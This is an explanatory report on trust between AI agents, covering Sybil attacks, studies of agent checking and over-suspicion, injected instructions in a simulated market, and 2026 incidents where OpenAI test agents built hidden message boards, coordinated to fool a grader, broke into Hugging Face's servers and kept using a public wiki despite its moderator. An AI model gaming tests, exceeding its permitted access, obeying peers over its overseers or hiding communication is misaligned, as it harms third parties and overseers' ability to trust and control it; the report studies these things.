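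Douceur considers how a computer could tell, without help from a central authority, that two names belong to different machines. It can give each name a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker whose machine is ten times as powerful as the weakest honest one can still pass as ten machines. The computer must also test every name at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzles for any number of names, one after another.

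Requiring recommendations from known names doesn't solve the problem. If three recommendations are enough to admit a new name, an attacker who controls three accepted names can add as many more as he likes. Douceur concludes that large networks can't rule out such attacks without an authority that ties each name to a separate party.

A few attackers can overwhelm a system if each of them can use many identities. Imagine a system with 1,000 participants that is safe as long as fewer than a third of its identities are hostile. If everyone has one identity, it can tolerate more than 300 hostile participants. But if 50 hostile participants run ten identities each and everyone else runs one, those 50 control 500 of the 1,450 identities, which is more than a third.

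Extra names also affect the one-meeting model, because q is a chance per meeting. An attacker who makes up 1 percent of the population but opens new accounts all day may account for half of the strangers anyone meets.

### What changes with AI agents

This arithmetic is the same whether the stranger is a person or a program. But AI agents change some of the assumptions behind it, starting with the idea that strangers make mistakes independently of one another.

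Many agents may be copies of one model, with the same flaw. Suppose 1,000 households use agents that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying a fraudulent invoice on any given day. If their errors are unrelated, about one household a day loses money, and all 1,000 losing money on the same day is practically impossible. If the agents are copies and the same invoice reaches all of them, nothing may happen for 999 days, and then all 1,000 pay. The average loss is the same, but H goes up because a bank can investigate and refund one payment a day much more easily than 1,000 at once, when the losses exceed its capacity to repair them.

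That example understates the risk because it assumes failures happen only by chance. A fraudster with access to the same model can test invoices on his own copy until one works, then send it to everyone else who uses the model. He can then exploit the flaw whenever he wants, even if it would rarely show up by accident.

A shared flaw also makes second opinions less useful. If one copy of a model writes a program and another reviews it, the reviewer may well miss the first copy's mistakes. The effect is much like that of Douceur's attack, although nobody has forged an identity and the two agents may have different owners. A check by a different model, a person or a simple fixed rule is more useful, even if it is less accurate on average, because it is less likely to go wrong in the same cases.

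Evidence about one copy of a model applies more widely than evidence about one person. The Linux developers were wrong to suspect everyone at the University of Minnesota because a few people there had deceived them. But if one copy of a model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, that is good evidence that other copies would too, and a reason to be careful with all of them until somebody fixes the flaw. It isn't evidence about their owners' motives, because an honest household's agent may have the same weakness as a swindler's. Similarly, a model's good record can show that a new copy is competent, but it is little evidence of who is giving that copy instructions.

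Speed also affects H. If a vandal makes one bad edit a minute and somebody stops him after ten minutes, there are ten edits to undo. An agent making 100 changes a minute would leave 1,000 in the same time, and other agents may already have acted on some of them. But programs can also do some checks very quickly, which lowers v. Speed favours accepting first only where detection and repair keep up with the agents, and checking first where automatic checks bring v close to zero.

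In repeated dealings, speed makes both the rewards of cooperation and the trouble from noise arrive sooner. The next round may be a second away, so a partner has little reason to discount it, which makes cheating less attractive if the partner can't change its name. But two agents that follow tit for tat, exchange a message every second and make a mistake once in a hundred messages will probably be retaliating against each other within a couple of minutes, long before either owner looks at the screen. Experiments have to measure how forgiving AI models are. If the models are strict, their owners have more reason to build in some forgiveness than two people who write to each other once a week do.

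The one-meeting model also assumes that q is independent of the default, but in practice q partly depends on it. People wrote programs to exploit tit for two tats because they expected to meet lenient players. If everybody knows that a widely used agent accepts first offers without checking, it will attract more bad offers, and an estimate of q made before the default became known will be too low.

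Agents can limit this by checking a random share of offers. Suppose an attacker gains $10 from each attempt that succeeds and spends $4 preparing each one. If checks always catch him, he loses money on average once agents check more than 60 percent of offers. This works less well as attempts get cheaper. If he can use an AI agent to prepare each attempt for $0.10, he will keep trying until agents check more than 99 percent of offers. At that rate, it is simpler to check every offer or to limit what an unchecked stranger can gain.

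Cooperation could be easier between programs than between people, because a program's owner can let others inspect it, while a person can't show a stranger how he makes decisions. In principle, this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A program could be written to cooperate if the other player's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of it would cooperate. If a player altered his copy to make it defect, the two would no longer match, so the other copy would defect too and he would get 1 point instead of 3.

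Letting others inspect its code can hurt a lenient agent, because a cheat can look for weak points in the rule. Tit for two tats, for example, is easy to exploit once somebody knows how it works. A generous agent can safely reveal that it forgives a third of defections, but not which ones it will forgive, so its random choices have to stay hidden even if the rest of its code is open.

In practice, the owner also has to prove that the code he shows is the code that is running. The readable part of an AI agent is mostly the program around the model, which determines the tools it can use and how much it can spend. The model itself consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what it will decide. Even after an inspection, the owner can change the model's instructions. The most useful things to inspect may therefore be the limits on what an agent can do. A partner who confirms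 that an agent can't spend more than £80 knows that one kind of harm is limited, without having to judge anyone's motives. The identical-code test protects better against cheats but is of little use between strangers. The household's agent and the heating firm's probably come from different companies, so they would fail it even if both were honest.

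## Do AI agents trust one another, and does it serve them?

An owner can use game theory to work out how forgiving an agent should be, but how the household's agent and the heating firm's agent behave will depend on the models they run on. Researchers have begun to measure this behavior, mostly by putting AI models into games and simulated workplaces and recording what they check, believe and pay for.

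### Paying to check a teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put four agents in an imaginary locked room. They escape if one of them gives the correct four-part password. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, an agent can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

Each agent starts a game with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password made from the endorsed answers. A correct password frees every agent still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that gave it. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. An agent's score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero otherwise.

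Three of the agents ran on the model Chen was testing. The fourth, D, was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. An agent that volunteers without checking D's answer saves a coin but stakes its life on that answer being right. Checks are therefore a better measure of an agent's trust in D than anything it says about D.

Some models are wary of everybody, so a raw count of checks would confuse temperament with trust. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally during a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. Its teammates were strangers every time. These are the average numbers of checks per game by the three agents together, counting only games in which D was right:

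| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by about 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4 mini cut them by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut them at all. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with these results. One Opus agent justified not checking by saying that the team had worked reliably since the third game.

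The drop reflects trust in the whole team more than trust in D. Only 7 percent of the memoryless GPT-5.1 agents' checks were on D, so nearly all the checks they later skipped would have been on other copies of GPT-5.1. D's share was low partly because every model checked the first two puzzles first and often never reached D's, which was fourth.

The models reacted differently when D made one mistake in the first game and then gave ten correct answers. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a partner that had made no mistakes, but less than they did with strangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to treating its team like strangers, while Sonnet's average did not change. GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 percent, up from 3 percent. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistake. This is less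 unfair than it looks, because the agents never saw D's wrong answer. They only saw teammates disagree about a puzzle or die on a wrong password, which doesn't always show who was at fault.

Two mistakes close together made the agents more suspicious of D than two far apart. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D when D was wrong in the first and second games, but 24 percent when D was wrong in the first and fifth, about the same as after one mistake. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. An agent that only counted mistakes would have treated the two cases alike. Chen suggests that the agents remember a partner as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a better story about an unreliable partner. However, the total number of checks hardly differed between the two schedules, so the timing affected whom the agents suspected more than how much they checked.

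GPT-5.1 had the highest score on every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. In the games where D's record included mistakes, 84 percent of GPT-5.1's agents survived, compared with 44 percent of Flash's. Flash's agents kept checking until they died, and 99 percent of their deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password.

This is good evidence that endless checking can be fatal, but it is fatal here because the game kills someone whenever the team hesitates. Delay caused most deaths for the other models too, including 68 percent of GPT-5.1's. If a wrong password had killed the whole team and waiting had been harmless, Flash's caution might have been the better strategy. Flash also scored badly when D was always right, so it may just be poor at the game, and its constant checking may be a symptom of that.

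The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each of the other schedules. The puzzles are simple arithmetic, and D doesn't react to how others treat it. More importantly, D never deceives anyone or gains from its mistakes, so the experiment tests whether agents learn who is accurate, not whether they can tell who means well. A patient deceiver like Jia Tan would probably have done well in it, since the capable models stopped checking partners who had been right for several games.

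### Requests from a fellow agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, studied a case where too much trust is dangerous. They gave 18 models from mid-2025 a request that would harm the computer the models were working on. The request came from the user, a document the agent read, or another agent. They stress that models which had resisted the request from other sources carried it out when another agent asked.

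This is true, but only of a few models. Most complied no matter where the request came from. Seventeen of the 18 complied with the user, 15 with the document and all 18 with the other agent. Only Llama 4 refused the user and obeyed the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 ignored the document and obeyed the agent, but they also obeyed the user.

The difference may be larger than the totals show, because a model counted as compliant if it gave in once in up to 18 attempts. A model that obeyed the user once and the other agent every time would look equally trusting of both. But the receiving agent's job was to carry out whatever the first agent sent, and the first agent passed on the command without the persuasive wording that had surrounded it. The receiving agent may have complied because its role required it or because nothing in the message looked suspicious. The experiment doesn't separate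 these explanations from trust in other agents.

A newer result suggests that many agents give little weight to who is asking. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with messages claiming authority for something the user had not allowed. The agents acted on them at similar rates whoever the sender was supposed to be.

Labels can still affect models' answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) asked 12 models questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. With no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. Telling a model that it and the seven others were all AI assistants raised this to 17.4 percent. The study also assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue" or "Group Green". Models switched to the wrong answer 16.4 percent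 of the time when it came from their own group and 4.2 percent when it came from the other.

Having one participant give the right answer didn't reliably help the model resist a wrong majority, though it often helps people. The model followed the majority even more often, 21.4 percent of the time on average, when the majority shared its label and the dissenter didn't.

These effects are small, and most of them disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Without labels, reasoning halved the rate of switching to 6.7 percent, and a shared label raised it only to about 8 percent. The result matters most for agents that answer without reasoning first to save time or money. For them, a label is very poor evidence of good faith, because any stranger can write "AI assistant" beside its name.

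### Buying from strangers

The household's search for a heating firm closely resembles the tasks in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. Agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors for invented customers, and agents for invented businesses answered their questions and sent them offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

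Trust worked well when the other side was honest. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for their customers. The agents asked about prices and seating, relied on the answers and paid.

The researchers then let some businesses lie in their descriptions by claiming awards they had not won, inventing happy customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or inserting text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although false instructions sometimes worked on Flash. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and false instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. Two customers who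 gave their agents the same instructions could therefore get very different results when dealing with the same dishonest business, depending on which model each had chosen.

Every model had another weakness that a business could exploit without lying. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Taking the first acceptable offer makes sense when all the offers are similar, but these agents often accepted one before checking whether they were. A heating firm could greatly improve its chances of winning the household's £80 by running a faster agent than its competitors.

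When the list of businesses grew from three to 100, customers got 4 percent less value with GPT-4o and 65 percent less with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

The market kept no record of past deals, so a cheated customer could not avoid the same business next time, and a business had no reputation to lose. Real markets usually have both records and reputations, but two agents that have never dealt with each other often start without either.

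### What agents say about their trust

Owners could ask an agent how much it trusts a partner. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers would mean anything. They paired each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) with a copy of itself, then tried to build trust through three rounds of friendly conversation, a prewritten conversation or an instruction describing a long collaboration.

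They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-question scale that psychologists use for people in close relationships, with questions such as whether a partner is dependable. The second was a set of investment games in which an agent decides how much money to hand to a partner, who might return some of it. In the third, the partner argued against the agent's earlier answer to a contentious question, and the researchers recorded whether the agent changed its mind.

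All three models were easier to persuade after a friendly conversation. The arguments were word for word the same with and without it, so the agents were responding to the relationship and not to better reasons. The other results were less consistent. After the friendly conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini expressed much more trust in their partners, while DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. Gemini also invested more money under most conditions, but DeepSeek invested less when the sums were large.

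Questionnaire answers were a poor guide to behaviour. The methods that raised stated trust the most did not raise the other measures the most, and sometimes raised them the least. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models were partly flattering their partner, since the partner itself asked the questions.

Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, since questions about faith are mostly about a partner's motives, while persuasion means accepting its claims and investment means giving it control of money. But the agents had no good reason to find an argument stronger after some small talk. The comparison also rests on only about two dozen ways of building trust and three models that newer ones have replaced. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for filtering messages between agents, reports a related problem. GPT-4o's ratings of how trustworthy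 messages were often failed to separate bad messages from good ones.

### Taking colleagues for saboteurs

Agents can also be far too suspicious. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible jobs. Each had four hours to rewrite the same program in a different programming language and get its version running on a shared computer. None knew at first that the others existed.

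Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. In runs with every model tested, the agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them in return. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the computer and disguised their own code as a rival's. One Opus 4.8 agent later admitted that its colleagues had behaved with integrity and it had not.

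How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the fight never ended. Many truces began when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide. Even Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

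Assuming good faith would have been correct at the start, since each agent was only trying to do its own job. It became harder to justify after the first act of sabotage, because by then the others were causing damage on purpose. MeatballWiki's contributors had warned that assuming the worst of people can bring it about, as happened here. A human editor whose changes keep disappearing may also assume the worst, but Wikipedia's page history shows her who undid them, and the limit on reverts forces both sides to stop.

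Good faith alone could not have settled the dispute either, because only one version could run on the shared computer. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a speed test decide. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up the jobs their users had given them, which ended the dispute peacefully but in a way the users might not have chosen.

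The experiment was designed to produce a conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often agents come into conflict by accident. It also included only Claude models. But it shows that copies of a model don't automatically treat each other as allies. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk to each other, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

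Some agents avoid such trouble by working separately. In another test, up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, many of which conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Agents that never depend on each other don't need trust, but they lose most of the benefit of working together. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

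Wikipedia asks its editors to assume that others mean well but still check their claims. The agents in these experiments often did the opposite. They accepted a business's invented awards or carried out a harmful command without asking where it came from, but saw malice in a colleague whose work got in their way. The studies used different models and tasks, so this may not be one consistent habit. Still, the results suggest that making agents more trusting or less trusting in general would fix one problem but worsen the other.

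### Trusting the right partner

An owner needs an agent whose trust is calibrated, meaning that it relies on each partner as much as that partner deserves and no more. The agent has to identify which partners are reliable and then act sensibly on what it has learned.

Many models can identify reliable partners when they have a record to look at. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick the most reliable of four partners from their past answers, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On one set of questions, most models were right more than 90 percent of the time. On a harder set, the leading models stayed above 85 percent, but two small models scored only 40 to 52.5 percent.

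Deciding whom to trust is harder when nobody has warned the agent that a partner may be lying. Anthropic tested this by having a model choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the model could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. Newer models generally did better. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent as the lies became more frequent. This is closer to a test of good faith than Chen's game, because the false reports came from a scout designed to lie and affected the model's decisions.

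A companion test required agents to believe a lone dissenter. Groups of four discussed a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, and each agent also knew something that the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some groups may have failed because an agent never mentioned what it knew, so the test doesn't measure trust alone. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can become harder to fool without ignoring unwelcome evidence.

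*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) is the most exact test so far of the second part of calibration. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or help a partner improve. Chu and Huang stated the chances and costs in each scenario, so they could calculate the best choice at every step, much as in the simple model of accepting, checking and refusing.

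GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97 percent of the scenarios. The other six models ranged from 57 percent (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). They often erred by being too cautious. In 32 scenarios the best opening move was to check no one, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the needless checks could not have improved any later decision, whatever the result. In one scenario, every model except Sol ran a test that carried a 0.30-point penalty and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

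The models usually responded to evidence but overreacted. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to payment by results after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for more than they needed both times. They demanded payment by results after a success and bought an expensive guarantee after a failure.

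This seems to contradict the market and peer-request experiments, where agents checked too little. One explanation is that Chu and Huang, like Chen, listed checking among the available actions, with a price, while a restaurant's description doesn't remind agents to check. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models, which understand in principle that sources have their own interests but don't act on this unless something prompts them to. An agent may therefore check too much when its instructions mention checking and too little when they don't.

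Several models also failed to account for what an agent can learn about a partner by working with it. In one scenario, an agent had to ship goods and had two advisers, each proposing a route. Reserving both routes lost slightly fewer points at first but would show only whether at least one of them had worked. Following a single adviser would show whether that adviser was any good, which improved later decisions. Over all three rounds, following one adviser lost 8.7 points on average and reserving both lost 9.3. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sonnet 5 chose the option with the smaller immediate loss 14 times and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it all 15 times, while Sol never did.

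Yet Sonnet 5 paid for the same kind of information in all seven scenarios that offered a formal audit instead of a chance to learn on the job. One reason to cooperate with strangers by default is that the result of a small job shows whether to give them a larger one. A model that overlooks this will undervalue cooperation and spend too much on inspections.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models exactly how likely each partner was to be reliable, but this didn't consistently help. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Even when these models didn't have to estimate the probability, they had trouble turning it into a decision.

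Each scenario in the benchmark gave the agents written rules about how partners behave and what each mistake costs, and most of the partners failed by chance rather than on purpose. The household's agent, working outside the benchmark, gets no such rules. Before it can decide whether a check on the heating firm is worth £2, it has to use whatever it can find out about a firm it has never dealt with to estimate how many firms cheat.

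## What happens when AI agents help strangers too readily?

The household's agent loses £80 if the heating firm cheats it, but two agents can also harm a third party by keeping their promises to each other. Suppose the agents of the only two heating firms in town agree to quote £200 for a repair that either firm would have done for £120 to win the job. Each presumes that the other will keep the agreement, both do, and the household pays £80 too much.

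This is collusion, or cooperation at an outsider's expense. The usual scores in the prisoner's dilemma leave it out because they count only the players. With Axelrod's payoffs, two players who cooperate get 6 points between them, 4 more than if both defect. If their cooperation harms an outsider by more than 4 points, it does more harm than good. The story behind the game's name also leaves out outsiders. Two suspects "cooperate" by refusing to talk to the police, which doesn't help the town if they are guilty.

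Wikipedia's rule avoids some of this because it defines good faith as meaning to help the encyclopedia. Editors presume that others have this aim, and anyone can check an article's history to see whether they do. Two friends who vouch for each other's invented articles are acting in bad faith, however well they treat each other. AI agents that meet by chance may have no such shared project. In two incidents in 2026, agents seem to have presumed only that other agents had the same goals as they did, and they were mostly right.

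### A message board for isolated agents

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI says no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

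On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave short messages in an internal service that supplied all the agents with software, and it used this to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI later allowed three people from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

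Most of these agents were trying to pass tasks they couldn't do. They thought an automatic grader would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that cheated, so they organised large projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on.

The investigators understand that OpenAI was not using a grader of this kind. The agents got the idea from a research paper about ExploitGym, and the agent that started the board passed it on as fact to the one that became the main organiser. Another agent predicted that many of the agents' computers would soon restart and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts did not come when it expected. These agents were trying to help but were wrong, like the newcomer who misreads a census table. The group did catch some errors, and had quickly disproved an earlier prediction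 of the same kind.

Some agents hoped to find details of the grader at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July one of them found a way to read files on the company's servers and shared it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own code inside the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

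The 90 percent figure applies only to agents that used the board regularly. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used it, and nobody knows how many of them would have joined the attack if they had.

### Helping peers, and at what price

The models write out their reasoning before they act, which gave the investigators evidence about motives that Wikipedia's editors never get. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Agents posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some handed over their notes when they were running out of time. The investigators noticed no free-riding, in which an agent would use the group's results but work only for itself. Agents rarely made explicit offers to trade help for help.

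Some agents also risked their own tasks. One volunteered for an experiment that might permanently crash its computer, announced it to the board and never reported back. Within minutes, others warned everybody not to repeat the test. The main organiser had recruiters look for agents with little time left. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment, arguing that the recruit had already ruined its own chances and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit seems to have gone ahead, but the investigators could not confirm it.

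These sacrifices were probably smaller than they look. Many volunteers believed the grader would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but called it off minutes before finishing because it decided the danger to its own task was too great.

The reasons agents gave for attacking Hugging Face also suggest that altruism was only part of the explanation. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these are six of the seven the model looked for:

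| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents thought the Hugging Face attack might help with their own tasks. That makes them less altruistic but hardly safer, because agents with compatible goals can help themselves and one another at the same time. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of one Claude model sabotaged each other when only one could succeed. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were also copies of a single model, but one agent could pass without preventing another from passing. Their cooperation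 is therefore probably explained more by their compatible goals than by the fact that they were copies.

The account of motives is less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that this may make the agents it read about seem more honest or better organised than they were, and they can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled them.

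OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, though it and the investigators agreed on the questions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who points out that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. The investigators want companies to keep inviting outsiders in and acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

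### Did training make them so helpful?

One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated strangers' requests as instructions. The investigators did not pursue this because OpenAI's training was outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI's own report says that it trains its leading models to divide up work and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool, and that it had trained the main model in the incident for persistence and teamwork. When its researchers reviewed the training records, they found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels, even with the official tool switched off, and that training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of practice with the official tool, where working with other agents helps. During one training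 run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a similar model that never trained with the tool. Other causes clearly mattered too, since agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were hard and when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent that can finish its task quickly has little reason to look for help.

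### Whose approval counted

Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it", treating its peers' actions as permission. On Wikipedia, by contrast, an editor's loyalty to the encyclopedia gives her grounds to object when her friends do something wrong.

A few agents did hold back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using login details it had no right to. In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

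Taking a critic's objection seriously worked well there, but inviting objections could also be an empty formality. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Wikipedia's ordinary procedure for deleting an article unless somebody objects gives editors seven days to object.

The agents almost never considered telling a person about the problem. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases where an agent considered it, and none followed through. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Others raised the problem on the board instead. A Wikipedia editor who suspects wrongdoing can go to an uninvolved administrator, but everyone on the board was involved. OpenAI's staff, who wanted an honest measurement, had no say there, and neither did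 Hugging Face. By Wikipedia's standard, the agents were acting in bad faith towards the project they were working on, however loyal they were to one another.

### Names that any agent could use

Agents chose their own names on the board and could post under any name. For several days this caused little trouble, because a name usually referred to one agent. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names and posted under the wrong one, setting off an action nobody wanted. Another agent wrote that a malicious impostor could also send such a message.

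Within about an hour, some agents began signing their messages using a standard computer security method. An agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and posts the other beside its name. It uses the secret key to sign each message, and anyone can use the posted key to check that the signature matches the message. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages.

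Some agents checked signatures before acting, and one planned to sign only high-stakes messages. Another considered whether to check a signature but apparently acted without checking, so a forged signature would also have worked. It then reported that it had acted on a signed authorisation.

Even a checked signature proves only that the sender holds the key first posted under that name. This prevents accidental impersonation, but it doesn't stop one agent from creating ten keys and posing as ten agents, the problem Douceur described. It also doesn't show what the sender wants. Signatures made it safer for agents to follow one another's orders, including orders to attack. The agent that signed the most messages, 90 of the 429, was helping to coordinate a break-in to OpenAI's own software service.

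### A public wiki as a notice board

Between May and July 2026, other OpenAI agents left messages for one another on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned wiki for German-speaking programmers that anyone could edit. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, pieced together what happened and published its findings in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves.

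According to Fortune (2026), the researchers think this was a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed these ones to use the web. Their tasks apparently had a time limit, and they left answers for one another to save time. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the sequence of events:

- On 24 May agents began posting lists of links.
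- On 2 June a human moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up.
- From 16 June agents made about 13,000 edits in a week.
- On 19 June they noticed that pages were disappearing and began making backup copies. One left a notice telling others where to look if its page vanished.
- On 22 June the activity stopped, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

A moderator following Wikipedia's rule on 24 May would have presumed that whoever posted the links meant no harm, and that may have been true. The agents seem to have been interested in the wiki only as somewhere to write. They were like the self-promoting musicians on Wikipedia, who intend neither to help nor to harm the encyclopedia.

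It became harder to presume good faith after the deletions. The notice about the backup page was considerate towards other agents, but it also helped them get round the person looking after the site. Some agents discussed impersonating the moderators, which is hard to explain innocently. The moderator could delete the pages without deciding what the agents had intended.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding sites besides DseWiki where agents had gathered. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argues that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate and form improvised groups, and that this could make it easier for them to develop harmful goals of their own. The two incidents support his prediction about communication and groups better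 than his concern about harmful goals. The agents mainly used their channels to do well on tests that OpenAI had given them, although nobody had told them to help "the collective".

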